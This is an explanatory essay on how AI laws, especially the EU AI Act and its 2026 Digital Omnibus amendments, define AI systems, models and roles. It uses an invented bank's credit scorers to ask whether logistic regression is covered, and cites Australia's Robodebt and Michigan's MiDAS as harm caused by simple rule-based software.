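# How mismatched legal categories misdirect safety obligations for AI systems

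## Legal categories and the duties attached to them

Laws on artificial intelligence (AI) define categories such as "AI system", "frontier model", "developer" or "high-risk", and attach duties to whatever or whoever falls under them, such as testing a program before release or reporting accidents. When a category does not match the risk, the law requires paperwork for harmless software, exempts harmful programs, or assigns duties to companies that cannot fulfill them.

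### From label to duty

To attach a duty to a legal category, a statute must specify what object it covers, who is responsible for that object, and what that person must do and when. Lawyers call the first two material scope and personal scope. The legal scholar Schuett (2019), in *Defining the scope of AI regulations*, also lists territorial and temporal scope, which are where a law applies and from what date. Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, propose nearly the same steps from a technical perspective. They want regulation to specify the regulated object, the responsible actor, and how a modification triggers obligations.

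Suppose a bank runs two programs. The older one is a logistic regression, a decades-old statistical method. It multiplies an applicant's income, debts and missed payments by fixed weights, adds the results into a score z, and converts the score into a probability of default, p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). The bank refuses anyone whose p is above 8%. The newer program is a loan assistant, which a software vendor built on another company's large language model. It reads payslips, chats with the applicant and writes a recommendation for the loan officer. Suppose also that parliament wants to prevent wrongful refusals by requiring that a program's error rates be tested on different groups of applicants before it is used.

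A statute covering "generative AI" would place the duty on the wrong system. It would apply to the assistant, even at a branch that uses it only to explain the forms, but not to the regression model used to turn away thousands of people a year.

Parliament then amends the law to cover any program that evaluates borrowers, but places the duty on the "developer", meaning whoever trained the model. This happens to work for the regression, because the bank's own statisticians fitted the weights. For the assistant, the developer is the language-model company, which has never seen the bank's lending policy or its applicants and so could not run the test. The vendor who wrote the assistant's instructions has no duty, and neither does the bank that follows the assistant's recommendations.

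A duty can fail to apply even when the law covers the right object and names the right person. Suppose the law covers both programs and names the bank, but the duty begins when a company "releases" a program to others. The bank runs both programs on its own machines and doesn't release them, so nobody has to test them.

*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) describes a mismatch between two definitions in the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a US federal bill. The bill defines "developer" broadly, as anyone who develops advanced AI for use in interstate or foreign commerce, and requires developers to hand over code, training data and model weights on request. It defines "deploy" narrowly, as giving access to someone outside the developer's custody. A company that builds a very large model only to automate its own research would arguably have to provide this information,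 but the bill's ban on non-compliant deployment would not apply if the model were only used inside the company.

### Over-inclusion, under-inclusion and proxies

A legal category is over-inclusive when it covers cases that need no regulation given the law's objective, and under-inclusive when it omits cases that do. Schuett links over-inclusiveness to the EU principle of proportionality and under-inclusiveness to effectiveness, and finds both faults in general definitions of AI. For example, a definition based on machines that achieve goals covers game-playing programs, which need no regulation, but omits a self-driving car that cannot reliably recognise pedestrians, because that car fails to achieve its goal.

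A legal category can include people it should exclude and exclude people it should include. A drinking age of 21 bars a responsible 20-year-old and permits a 40-year-old who handles alcohol badly. Judith Wagner DeCew, reviewing the legal philosopher Frederick Schauer's work on rules, gives the drinking age as an example, along with the generalisation that driving above 55 miles per hour is hazardous. She reports Schauer's view that such rules are not defective merely because they give the wrong result in some cases. A counterexample raises the question of whether to keep or revise the rule, and it may well be right to keep it.

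Age here is a proxy, a measurable feature that stands in for the one officials care about. AI laws also rely on proxies, including a program's technique, its area of use, its developer's revenue and the amount of computation used to train it. Each of these correlates only partly with risk, so each will put some cases in the wrong category, however carefully drafters choose the wording or the threshold.

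Parliament could require tests for "any software that may seriously harm a borrower", but this category would be hard to apply, even though in theory it fits the risk perfectly. The bank would have to decide whether its regression falls under it, and the regulator would have to be able to prove the bank wrong. This is why Schuett counts precision and practicability among the requirements for a legal definition. People should be able to tell clearly, with little effort and from information they normally have, whether a case is covered. Precision is required by the principle of legal certainty in the EU and by the vagueness doctrine in the United States, under which a statute fails if people of ordinary intelligence must guess at its meaning. A duty to test before release also has to apply before anyone knows whether the program does harm, so its trigger must be something visible early on.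 However, companies that want to avoid the duty can see that trigger too.

Legislators do revise these categories. Under the EU AI Act, an AI system can count as high-risk because it is a "safety component" of a regulated product. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed the definition of that term. According to its recitals, the old definition risked extending the high-risk class "beyond what is justified by the risk-based approach". Under the new wording, a component has a safety function only if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property, which excludes features meant solely for convenience or better performance. The drawback is that the provider states the intended purpose, but the legislators kept a second route into the category. A component whose failure endangers people or property is still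 a safety component, whatever its maker intended.

### Where a model ends and a system begins

Much of AI law treats models and systems as separate objects with separate owners, so who has which duties depends on where the law draws the line between them. A model consists of parameters, also called weights, which are numbers that training repeatedly adjusts using data, and an architecture, which specifies how to calculate with them. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used in training. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model, usually on much less data. A system is something a person can use. It consists of one or more models, an interface and any other components, such as standing instructions, filters or a database. In the invented bank, the regression's weights and formula are the model, and the system also includes the web form and the 8% cut-off.

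Legal and technical texts are much less tidy than this. Sun and colleagues searched three academic databases for work since 2012 in which a word like "definition" or "taxonomy" appeared within four words of "AI model", "AI system" or a synonym. They screened 896 records and kept 37 studies. They also manually reviewed more than 80 official and technical documents, mostly from the EU, the United States, China and international bodies. Across both searches, they found 83 definitions of "AI system" and related terms but only 43 of "AI model", with some double counting. The academic search covered only English-language work, so the tally probably under-represents other traditions. The imbalance is still awkward because the EU now gives model providers separate duties.

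Few binding instruments define general-purpose AI either. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) covers the EU and nineteen other jurisdictions that host no leading AI developer. Of the binding instruments identified there, three-quarters do not define the term. The definitions are concentrated in guidance and strategy papers, where precision has the least consequence.

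Sun and colleagues trace most existing definitions to the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries, and through it to Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*. International standards, the US government's risk framework and the EU AI Act all draw on the OECD's wording, which has changed over time. In 2019 the OECD described a model as a representation of the environment in which a system acts, roughly a map that the system consults. In 2022 it combined that representation with the logic that turns inputs into outputs. By 2024 "model" could mean almost any function from inputs to outputs, including one that picks the action itself, though the same document still used the older senses as well.

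This does little damage in a voluntary vocabulary, and the OECD said openly that its definition of an AI system does not address liability. But the EU then adopted the vocabulary in a statute that allocates responsibility, where it can be hard to tell what counts as the system. On a strict reading of the OECD's 2019 text, software that produces a credit score is not an AI system by itself, because it lacks an "actuator", something that acts on the world. The OECD's diagram allows the actuator to be a human, so the system would be the program plus the bank employee who signs the refusal. A duty to test "the system" would then mean testing the program and the employee together.

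Sun and colleagues propose defining the model as the trained parameters and their architecture, and assigning everything else in the product to the system. Anyone with access to the files could apply this boundary. The loan assistant's standing instructions, randomness setting and database of lending rules would belong to the system. A fine-tuning adapter, a small block of extra trained numbers that a developer attaches to a frozen model, would be part of the model. The vendor would therefore change the model by fine-tuning the assistant on the bank's past decisions, but only the system by pasting the lending policy behind those decisions into the instructions, though the effect on applicants may be much the same.

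The distinction between a model and the service built on it was central to a Chinese criminal case. In September 2025, a Shanghai court convicted the two developers of AlienChat, a companion app running on another company's language model, of producing obscene materials for profit. The defendants argued that the capacity for sexual content came with the model. The court held them responsible for the instructions they had written, the way they had configured the safety limits, and the overall design of the interaction. Italy's data protection authority faced a harder case in 2023, when it restricted ChatGPT. Its order applied to the service, but part of the complaint concerned personal data used in training, which may remain in the model's parameters. The mismatch did little harm because OpenAI controlled both the service and the model. If different companies had owned them, the order would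 have applied to a company that could not correct the model.

The proposal is meant for neural networks, so it doesn't officially settle how to classify the regression, although the regression's weights would fit the wording. It counts filters as system components in one passage, but in another it treats them as possible parts of a model if they contain trained parameters. It also doesn't specify how much fine-tuning turns an old model into a new one. Companies blur the line between model and system in their own documents too. For example, Google DeepMind's "model card" for Gemini 3 Pro describes safety filtering at the product level. Sun and colleagues are not very worried about these problems. They consider the boundary useful only as long as it follows real differences in who controls what, and think lawmakers should revise or drop it when it no longer does.

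### The EU AI Act and its timetable

The EU AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689, sorts AI mostly by use. It prohibits a short list of practices, and most of its substantive obligations apply only to high-risk systems (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026, *Regulating AI Agents*). A system is high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of a product, covered by certain EU product laws listed in Annex I, or if its intended purpose falls in one of eight areas listed in Annex III, such as education or the administration of justice. Late in the negotiations, lawmakers added separate rules for general-purpose AI models, which competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. Stricter rules apply to models with systemic risk, which the Act presumes when training used more than 10^25 operations. *Article 3*, in the European Commission's text, defines the two main roles. A provider develops a system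 or a general-purpose model, or has it developed, and supplies it under its own name. A deployer uses a system under its own authority, other than for private purposes. The article also defines "intended purpose" as the use that the provider specifies in its instructions, sales material and technical documentation.

The Digital Omnibus changed the AI Act's dates. The Council of the EU gave its final approval on 29 June 2026, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, a notice from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), and the law entered into force on 27 July. Its recitals attribute the delay to the high-risk rules to the late arrival of technical standards and national authorities. The later dates in the current timetable below are from *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026), by the think tank Future of Privacy Forum (FPF).

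| Date | What begins to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The original prohibitions |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for new general-purpose models, including the systemic-risk tier |
| 2 August 2026 | The Act in general, apart from provisions with their own dates |
| 2 December 2026 | A new ban on AI that generates child sexual abuse material or intimate images of real people without consent; marking of synthetic content by generators already on the market before August 2026 |
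| 2 August 2027 | Duties for general-purpose models already on the market before August 2025 |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties in the Annex III areas (previously 2 August 2026) |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in regulated products (previously 2 August 2027) |

The invented bank falls under Annex III, which, as reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, covers systems intended to evaluate people's creditworthiness or set their credit score, with an exception for fraud detection. The law firm William Fry reads the Commission's guidelines as treating such a system as high-risk whatever else it does. The category applies regardless of technique, so it covers both the regression and the assistant, provided that the regression counts as an "AI system". The Act exempts systems that perform only a narrow procedural or preparatory task, but the bank can't use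 this exemption because, as the German regulator notes in the Bundesnetzagentur's *High-risk AI systems*, a system that profiles people is always high-risk, and scoring a borrower is profiling.

The Act gives the bank different roles for the two programs. The bank built the regression for its own use, which the Act treats as putting a system into service, so the bank is both provider and deployer. With the assistant, the vendor is the provider of the system, the language-model company is the provider of a general-purpose model, and the bank is only a deployer. The provider of a high-risk system must run a quality management system and put the product through a conformity assessment before selling it. The deployer's duties concern correct use, human oversight and monitoring, according to *Targeted stakeholder consultation on classification of AI systems as high risk* by AFME, a European finance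 trade body. So the heaviest testing falls to the vendor, who chooses neither the applicants nor the bank's lending policy. *Transparent Information Flow Modeling for Role-Aware AI Act Assessment* (2026) reports an argument by Michael Veale and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius that separating provider from deployer fails to reflect how organisations share responsibility for systems that keep changing.

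Under the amended Act, the high-risk duties apply to a system that was in service before their start date only if its design changes significantly after that date. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even without such a change. A private bank that put its regression model into service in 2026 can therefore keep using it to refuse borrowers indefinitely without meeting those duties, as long as it leaves the design alone, whereas a vendor that keeps redesigning its loan assistant will eventually bring it under them.

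## The EU definition of an AI system and ordinary statistical software

The EU's high-risk duties apply to the bank's regression only if it is an "AI system". Negotiators took almost three years to agree on a definition of that term, and banks and civil-liberties campaigners still disagree about whether it covers a standard method of credit scoring.

### From a list of techniques to "infers"

The Commission's first proposal, in April 2021, defined an AI system partly by how its developers had built it. The term covered software that produced outputs such as predictions or decisions to meet objectives set by people, and that used at least one technique listed in Annex I. The annex listed machine learning, in which a program's parameters come from data, and logic- and knowledge-based methods such as expert systems, which apply rules written by specialists. It also listed statistical approaches,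 Bayesian estimation, and search and optimisation methods. Read literally, the definition covered a spreadsheet that fits a trend line to last year's sales and a satnav that searches for the shortest route.

In December 2022 the Council, which represents the member states' governments, deleted the annex and kept only machine learning and logic- and knowledge-based methods. In June 2023 the European Parliament removed all techniques from the definition and borrowed the OECD's approach. Parliament did not intend to exempt simple software, however. In draft recital 6a, it warned that "comparably simpler techniques", such as Bayesian estimation or decision trees, could also lead to legal gaps, especially when developers combined them with machine learning.

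Seven financial trade bodies tried to change that sentence in January 2024, a month after negotiators reached a political agreement. Their joint statement, *Understanding Credit Scoring* (European Banking Federation, 2024), proposed adding linear and logistic regression to the list of simple techniques and replacing "in particular when" with "only when". This would have reversed the recital, because the law would no longer have needed to address a regression running on its own.

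Neither version made it into the Act. Article 3(1) closely follows wording that the OECD published in November 2023, and it names no technique. Recital 12, which explains the article, mentions machine learning and logic- and knowledge-based approaches but does not mention statistical methods. Lawmakers left the rest to guidelines that the Act required the Commission to write.

### Why one element does most of the work

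Under Article 3(1), an AI system runs on a machine, has at least some autonomy, and may go on adapting once it is in use. It pursues stated or unstated objectives and "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs". Those outputs include predictions, content, recommendations and decisions, and they can affect either the physical world or a virtual environment. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) divide this definition into seven elements.

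Most software has six of the definition's elements. Suppose that the bank, before it hired statisticians, used a scorecard that a loan officer had written by hand. The program adds one point for each missed payment and two points for debts above a year's income, and it refuses anyone with four points or more. It runs on a computer, so it is machine-based. Its objective is to avoid bad loans, its output is a decision, and that decision influences an environment. The Commission counts even a flow of data as an environment. Adaptiveness is optional because the definition uses the word "may".

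The autonomy requirement doesn't exclude the scorecard either. The Commission asks only for some independence from human involvement, and a program has enough if it produces an output by itself from data that a person typed in. The law firm Linklaters, in *EU – Guidance on "AI systems"*, objects that most computer programs, including word processors, run automatically once written.

The scorecard meets every part of the definition except inference. Recital 12 excludes systems based on "rules defined solely by natural persons to automatically execute operations", and the loan officer wrote every rule. Now suppose the bank replaces the officer's points with weights fitted to 50,000 past loans. In daily use, the program still does much the same arithmetic, multiplying, adding, and comparing the result with a cut-off.

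This difference matters because the Commission reads "infers how to generate outputs" as referring to the phase in which developers build a system. Recital 12 likewise mentions a capability to derive models or algorithms from data. If inference meant only calculating an output from an input, both the handwritten scorecard and a pocket calculator would meet that requirement.

On this account the regression looks like an AI system. The Commission describes supervised learning as learning a mapping from labelled data and applying it to new cases, and gives the example of a spam filter trained on emails people marked as spam or not spam. A regression trained on loans marked "repaid" or "defaulted" learns in the same way.

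### What the Commission excludes

The Commission then lists four groups of systems that can infer "in a narrow manner" but may still fall outside the definition because they have a limited capacity to analyse patterns and adjust their output autonomously.

| Excluded group | Examples in the guidelines | Ground for exclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Basic data processing | Database queries, ordinary spreadsheets, sales dashboards | The software follows fixed instructions, without learning, reasoning or modelling |
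| Classical heuristics | A chess program that evaluates positions by set rules | The program applies predefined rules and does not learn from data |
| Simple prediction | Using last week's average temperature as tomorrow's forecast | A basic statistical rule can achieve the same performance |
| Improving mathematical optimisation | Learned shortcuts in weather simulation; allocating satellite bandwidth | The software infers, but does not go beyond basic data processing; long use may indicate this |

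Excluding the first two groups follows from recital 12, since people wrote all the rules, but the exclusion of human-written rules is shaky. An expert system also consists of rules that people wrote, and the Commission counts early expert systems for medical diagnosis as AI. It also refers to "certain non-AI medical device expert systems" without explaining how they differ. It lists search methods among the AI techniques, although the excluded chess program works by searching through possible moves. *The Commission's guidelines on AI systems* (2025), on the legal blog Data Protection Report, traces the contradiction to recital 12 itself and concludes that basic rules seem to be excluded and complex ones covered, whoever wrote them. The loan officer's scorecard is probably basic enough to be excluded, but one with 400 interacting rules might not be.

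The grounds for the other two groups are harder to find in the Act. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties' *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity* (2025) points out that under recital 12 a system goes beyond basic data processing if it enables "learning, reasoning or modelling", any one of which is enough. A technique's age and performance are irrelevant to that test. To explain the age criterion, Data Protection Report suggests that the Act may be aimed at new technologies whose risks nobody fully understands yet. But lawmakers put credit scoring on the high-risk list even though banks have long experience with it.

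### The sentence on regression

Luca Bertuzzi (2024), a journalist at the news service MLex, reported that December in *Inside the financial sector's uphill battle to escape the EU's AI Act* that the Commission had told representatives of EU countries that it considered regression techniques to be AI. Two months later the guidelines were late because Commission departments disagreed about whether the definition should cover logistic regression, according to Bertuzzi (2025) in *Financial sector sees last-minute disagreements over EU's definition of AI system*. The guidelines published on 6 February 2025 mentioned regression in their list of exclusions. Leaseurope, one of the seven trade bodies behind the 2024 statement, says that it and others in the sector helped to shift the Commission towards a narrower interpretation. The Commission kept the sentence on regression when it formally adopted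 the guidelines on 29 July 2025.

That sentence, in paragraph 42, excludes systems used to improve mathematical optimisation, or to speed up or approximate "traditional, well established optimisation methods, such as linear or logistic regression methods". Grammatically, regression is an example of the established method, and the exempt system is the newer one that speeds it up or approximates it. So a program that found a regression's weights faster would be exempt, but a regression that scores borrowers would not be, because it isn't speeding up or approximating another method.

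ICCL reads the passage this way, relying on paragraph 45, where the Commission contrasts adjustments that improve a system's computational performance with adjustments to its "decision making models". Using a regression to decide about people involves the second kind of adjustment, so ICCL concludes that the Act still covers such use. The Commission's examples also support this reading, since they concern weather models and satellites and none involves a decision about a person.

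The next sentence of paragraph 42 supports the banks' position. It states that "those models" can infer but do not go beyond basic data processing, and it gives many years of use as an indication of this. That description fits regression far better than machine-learned shortcuts for simulating clouds. It would also be strange to exempt a machine-learning tool that imitates a regression while regulating the regression itself. The German Banking Industry Committee's *Key Considerations for the Implementation of the AI Act* (2026), a position paper for the country's banks and insurers, accordingly treats the guidelines as explicitly excluding linear and logistic regression.

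The sentence is hard to interpret partly because its drafters confused a statistical model with an optimisation method. Logistic regression is the model, and software uses an optimisation method, such as gradient descent, to find its weights. As a result, neither interpretation makes sense of every word.

The wording and the examples favour ICCL, but the lobbying history suggests that at least some officials intended what the banks had asked for. Neither side can rely on the guidelines in court, because they are not binding and only the Court of Justice of the EU can interpret the Act authoritatively. A judge starting from Article 3(1) and recital 12 would find that the software uses a model derived from data and that there is no exception for old techniques, so the banks seem more confident than their position warrants.

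### Two credit scorers

Suppose the bank builds two new scorers and puts them into service in 2028, after the high-risk duties have begun to apply. They use the same applicant information and the same 8% cut-off to decide on consumer loans, and they have the same error rate on past borrowers. One is a logistic regression, and the other is a boosted-tree model, which adds up the results of several hundred small decision trees. Each tree sorts applicants with a few yes-or-no questions, and each new tree corrects some of the errors of the earlier ones.

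For an applicant with characteristics x₁ to xₖ, the regression calculates a score

z = w₀ + w₁x₁ + … + wₖxₖ,

where the w's are the fitted weights. With 300 trees, the other model calculates

z = f₁(x) + f₂(x) + … + f₃₀₀(x),

where each f is one tree's contribution. Both then convert z into a probability of default, p, with the same formula as the bank's older regression. Training can even minimise the same penalty for both, −[y ln p + (1 − y) ln(1 − p)], summed over past loans, with y equal to 1 for a default and 0 for a repaid loan. The models differ only in the shape of z. In the regression, a missed payment adds the same amount whatever the applicant's income, unless the statisticians build in a combined term. The trees can learn by themselves that it matters more at low incomes.

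The boosted-tree model is machine learning, and scoring consumers for loans is a listed use, so on the ordinary reading the model is a high-risk AI system. As its provider, the bank would have to manage risks, govern its training data, make the system transparent, arrange human oversight and register it in the EU database (Jones Day, *Draft EU Guidelines Clarify When AI Systems Are High-Risk*, 2026). It would also need practices for detecting, preventing and correcting bias. As a deployer, the bank would have to assess the effects on people's fundamental rights, a duty that begins on 2 December 2027 (Rijo, *Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing*, 2026). Some of this would overlap with what banks already do, and the Act treats compliance with similar rules in financial law as compliance with some of its own provisions.

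The regression carries either all of these duties or none of them.

| Interpretation of the guidelines | Logistic regression | Boosted trees |
|---|---|---|
| ICCL's: the exclusion covers only tools that improve optimisation | High-risk duties | High-risk duties |
| The banks': a stand-alone regression is not an AI system | No high-risk duties | High-risk duties |
| Paragraph 49 taken literally, if regression is a "basic" rule | No high-risk duties | No high-risk duties |

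The last row comes from the exclusion for simple prediction in paragraph 49, which covers any system whose "performance can be achieved via a basic statistical learning rule", even if the system technically relies on machine learning. If a logistic regression counts as such a rule, the boosted-tree model is also exempt, because the regression matches its error rate. The Commission probably did not intend this, since its own examples are plain averages. But a test based on performance can exempt a complicated model because it performs no better than a simple one, even though the complicated model may be harder to check.

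The applicants face much the same danger from either program. An applicant with a regression score of z = −2.6 has a 6.9% predicted probability of default and gets a loan. Suppose the regression has also learned to add 0.3 for a district with many past defaults. The same applicant living there would have z = −2.3 and a probability of 9.1%, and the bank would refuse the loan. If most residents of the district belong to one ethnic minority, the program may screen out members of that minority who would have repaid. The boosted trees could learn the same penalty from the same data.

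The penalty is easier to spot in the regression, where anyone with access to the weights can see the 0.3, than in the other model, where the district's effect may be spread over dozens of trees. But the 0.3 is attached to a district, not an ethnic group, so someone still has to compare refusals across groups to notice the problem. The duties on data and bias exist to make the provider do that comparison, and under the banks' interpretation they would not apply to the regression.

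### Whether the technique should matter

In 2024 the European Banking Federation and its co-signatories argued for treating the two scorers differently because traditional scoring techniques are "rule-based" and do not learn continuously. Calling them rule-based is misleading, because the rule in a fitted regression comes from data. It is true that they do not learn continuously, but a boosted-tree model also stays fixed after training unless the bank retrains it, and Article 3(1) makes adaptation optional. The real difference between the two scorers is transparency, which is sensible for a regulator to care about but which Article 3(1) does not mention.

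In an opinion on the Digital Omnibus, the European Central Bank (2026) asked lawmakers to expressly exclude linear and logistic regression from the high-risk category when lenders use them for credit scoring. It argued that a limited and stable set of parameters fully explains how such a model works, while the Act's stricter requirements are mainly meant for opaque systems. It also argued that supervisors already scrutinise these models, so the extra duties would add cost without much reducing risk. According to the German Banking Industry Committee, the existing controls include independent validation, regular back-testing and a full record of how the model reaches its decisions.

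These controls are substantial, but their main purpose is to keep banks solvent, and a bank can turn away creditworthy members of a minority for years and remain solvent. The European Central Bank says in the same opinion that banking supervisors do not share the mandate or priorities of the authorities that enforce the AI Act, and that they generally "will not or cannot" pursue breaches of it.

Excluding regression from the definition of AI would exempt more systems than excluding it from one high-risk use. The European Central Bank's request concerns credit scoring, where supervisors at least look at the models. Changing the definition would also exempt regressions that screen job applicants or assess claims for public benefits, where there may be no such supervisor. The Act's prohibitions would no longer apply to the excluded systems either.

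An exemption for a technique also gives companies a reason to choose that technique. Applicants may benefit if a bank gives up a slightly more accurate boosted-tree model for a regression that its staff can explain. In the example, though, the bank would save the cost of compliance and applicants would lose the bias checks. A company could also use a regression but keep much of the complexity, by training boosted trees to find which combinations of income, age and district predict default and then entering those combinations as fixed inputs to a logistic regression.

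Both the European Central Bank and the German committee accept that a regression inside a larger AI system should not be exempt. The committee would treat a regression as part of an AI system where other components materially shape its decision logic, for example by generating inputs in a way that fixed rules do not fully determine. This test covers components that run alongside the regression in deployment. It is less clear how it applies when the trees were used only during development and the company deploys the regression alone. Regulators would have to examine how the company developed the model, because the finished program would look like any other regression.

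### How much turns on the definition

The opposite complaint is that Article 3(1), even with these exclusions, covers much harmless software. A spam filter, for instance, counts as an AI system. Linklaters finds no clear line between an old arcade game and AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, and thinks the guidelines leave the grey area about as large as before.

Yet the spam filter faces very few obligations under the Act. The heavy duties apply only to AI systems that also fall into a second category, such as "high-risk", and the Commission expects the vast majority of AI systems to face no requirements. Linklaters suggests that the definition may not matter much in practice, because the sophisticated technology needed for the heavily regulated uses will often clearly be AI, and whether other systems count as AI makes little difference.

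The Commission overstates the point slightly, because one duty did apply to any program that met the definition. Article 4 required every provider and deployer of an AI system to ensure that its staff had a sufficient understanding of AI. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) weakened this to a duty to take measures that support such understanding, partly because the old version was a burden on smaller companies. Wrongly calling a program an AI system now burdens its owner even less than before.

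So Linklaters' argument answers the complaint about harmless software well but the worry about risky software poorly, because a program must both meet the definition and count as high-risk before the heavy duties apply. Wrongly including a spam filter in the definition adds almost no duties, while wrongly excluding a credit scorer removes every high-risk duty. The claim that heavily regulated uses need sophisticated technology also fails for credit scoring, where lenders say they mostly use simple statistics. Data Protection Report thought that excluding regression could be "hugely impactful" for this reason. Simple software can also do damage without learning from data, as Australia's Robodebt scheme and Michigan's MiDAS system did when they wrongly accused many thousands of people.

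Data Protection Report's advice to companies reflects the same asymmetry. It recommends first asking whether a tool falls under a listed use, and only then checking whether the tool is an AI system. For prohibited practices, it suggests largely skipping the definition, because such practices are likely to create legal risks under other laws anyway. The companies with reason to contest the definition legally are therefore lenders, insurers and employers that use simple models.

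Some banks can put off the question of whether their statistical models are AI systems, because the Act exempts systems already in service until their design changes significantly. It is unclear whether refitting a regression's weights to newer loans counts as such a change, so a bank that refits its model every year can't be sure it is still exempt.

### Requests for a clearer answer in 2026

By April 2026 the German banks and insurers feared that they were losing the exemption. Their position paper cites unspecified "indications" that the EU's AI Office, the Commission department that helps to enforce the Act, might be reconsidering its interpretation and extending the definition to common statistical methods. It adds that some national supervisors were having difficulty with the question. This is only the industry's account. In an opinion a month earlier, the European Central Bank had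 also treated the matter as unsettled, naming paragraph 42 as a place where the Commission could add an express exclusion.

Neither the definition nor the guidelines appears to have changed since. The Digital Omnibus narrowed the definition of "safety component" and added definitions for companies of different sizes, but its recitals on those changes do not mention regression. In May 2026, after the German paper, the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) still quoted Article 3(1) in its original form and referred readers to the 2025 guidelines for its meaning. The Court of Justice has not yet ruled on whether the definition covers regression either, so a bank designing a regression for 2028 has to decide for itself whether to prepare for the high-risk duties.

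## Robodebt and MiDAS: serious harm from simple software

Banks and campaigners disagree about regression, which learns its weights from data. Australia's Robodebt scheme was simpler and involved no learning. Its central step was to divide a person's yearly income by 26, and on that basis the government unlawfully claimed debts from more than 400,000 people.

### Robodebt's averaging error

The scheme began in 2015 as a budget measure to recover supposed overpayments to welfare recipients since the 2010–11 financial year, according to a summary of the report by the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a later public inquiry. Benefits depended on a person's earnings in each fortnight, which recipients had reported to Centrelink, the welfare agency. The tax office's figure covered the whole year, so to compare the two, the scheme assumed that people had earned the annual total in 26 equal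 parts.

Suppose a benefit pays A$500 a fortnight, minus 50 cents for every dollar that the person earns above A$100. The real rates were more complicated, but the error works the same way. With fortnightly earnings of e, the entitlement is

B(e) = max(0, 500 − 0.5 × max(0, e − 100)).

A casual worker at a packing plant earns $2,000 a fortnight for half the year. The plant has no work for her in the other half, so she claims the benefit and truthfully reports that she earned nothing. Her annual income is $26,000, which averages $1,000 a fortnight.

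| | Actual earnings | Correct benefit | Benefit paid | Averaged earnings | Benefit after averaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 fortnights at the plant | $2,000 | $0 | $0 | $1,000 | $50 |
| 13 fortnights without work | $0 | $500 | $500 | $1,000 | $50 |

She appears to have received $450 too much in each of the 13 fortnights without work, so the scheme calculates a debt of $5,850, although she owes nothing. A colleague who earned $1,000 a fortnight all year, and hid it while claiming the full benefit for 13 fortnights, would owe $5,850. The tax office has the same annual total for both, so no calculation from that total can tell them apart. Peter Whiteford, who analysed averaging for the inquiry, pointed out in The Conversation that students were especially exposed because the tax year and the academic year do not coincide.

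Mortgage Business reported that the scheme raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts between July 2015 and November 2019. The government recovered more than $750 million of this from 381,000 people, according to The New Daily (2023). The Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* puts the number of victims higher, at more than 500,000. The Federal Court found the method unlawful in 2019, and the government agreed to a $1.2 billion settlement the next year. UTS (2026), a Sydney university, puts the eventual cost of redress at about $2 billion, more than the scheme had claimed in debts.

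Catherine Holmes, who headed the inquiry, reported in July 2023. In a preface reprinted in the Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), she called income averaging without other evidence a "patently unreliable methodology". The inquiry also heard from mothers whose children had died by suicide after receiving debt notices.

### MiDAS's fraud findings

Michigan automated its unemployment insurance after the 2008 recession, when the state's unemployment agency owed the federal government $3.8 billion, according to an explainer from the University of Michigan's Ford School (2024). The $47 million Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) started in late 2013 and decided whether people qualified for benefits and whether they had committed fraud. It replaced human adjudicators, Michigan Public (2015) reported, and a state report described it as designed to operate without human intervention.

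By mid-2015 MiDAS had flagged 53,633 cases of fraud. According to GovTech's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate*, records that the *Detroit Free Press* obtained point to a data-import fault that often led the system to accuse people without all the information it needed. Michigan's Auditor General found in February 2016 that MiDAS had approved benefits, paid them, and then reversed the approvals. FOX 17's *State audit shows UIA computer failures* (2016) describes the result as trumped-up fraud charges with demands for repayment. Some innocent people faced fines of tens of thousands of dollars, and Michigan Building Trades, a union paper, reports bankruptcies and garnished wages.

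A state review found that 93% of the fraud findings it examined were wrong, according to Michigan Public's *State review* (2016). The usual estimate is that at least 20,000 people were falsely accused. There would be about 50,000 false accusations if the 93% rate held for all 53,633 cases, but the review covered only some of them. Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017) gives a similar error rate of 92%, apparently because only 8% of appeals ended with a finding of fraud. Appeals are weaker evidence about the whole caseload, since innocent people are more likely to appeal. Claimants waited nearly nine years for a settlement.

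### Would either count as an AI system?

Robodebt would not be an AI system under the EU definition, because people wrote its averaging rule and the definition excludes systems that only follow rules written by people. The AI Act's high-risk duties would therefore not have applied to it, although Annex III lists systems that public authorities use to grant, reduce or reclaim benefits as high-risk. Those duties would have applied to a program that had learned to estimate fortnightly earnings from past payslips, even though it might well have made fewer mistakes.

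MiDAS is harder to classify, because press accounts mostly describe its errors and give little detail on how its designers made the fraud rules. The system would probably fall outside the definition if they wrote simple rules by hand, but it might fall inside if they fitted even one important rule to past cases. Claimants would be in the same position either way, because missing data can ruin the output of both kinds of program.

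*Use of automated decision-making by government* (2024), a consultation paper from Australia's Attorney-General's Department, states that relatively simple rules-based systems produce most of the federal government's automated decisions. A law limited to software that learns would not cover most of these decisions.

### Safeguards that work for any technique

Australian officials could have tested averaging on a few hundred old files for which they already had payslips. The packing worker's file alone would have produced a false debt. In Michigan, if the 93% error rate was typical, someone who checked ten randomly chosen fraud findings by hand before the state sent notices would almost certainly have found the problem. The chance that all ten were correct was 0.07¹⁰, or about three in a trillion.

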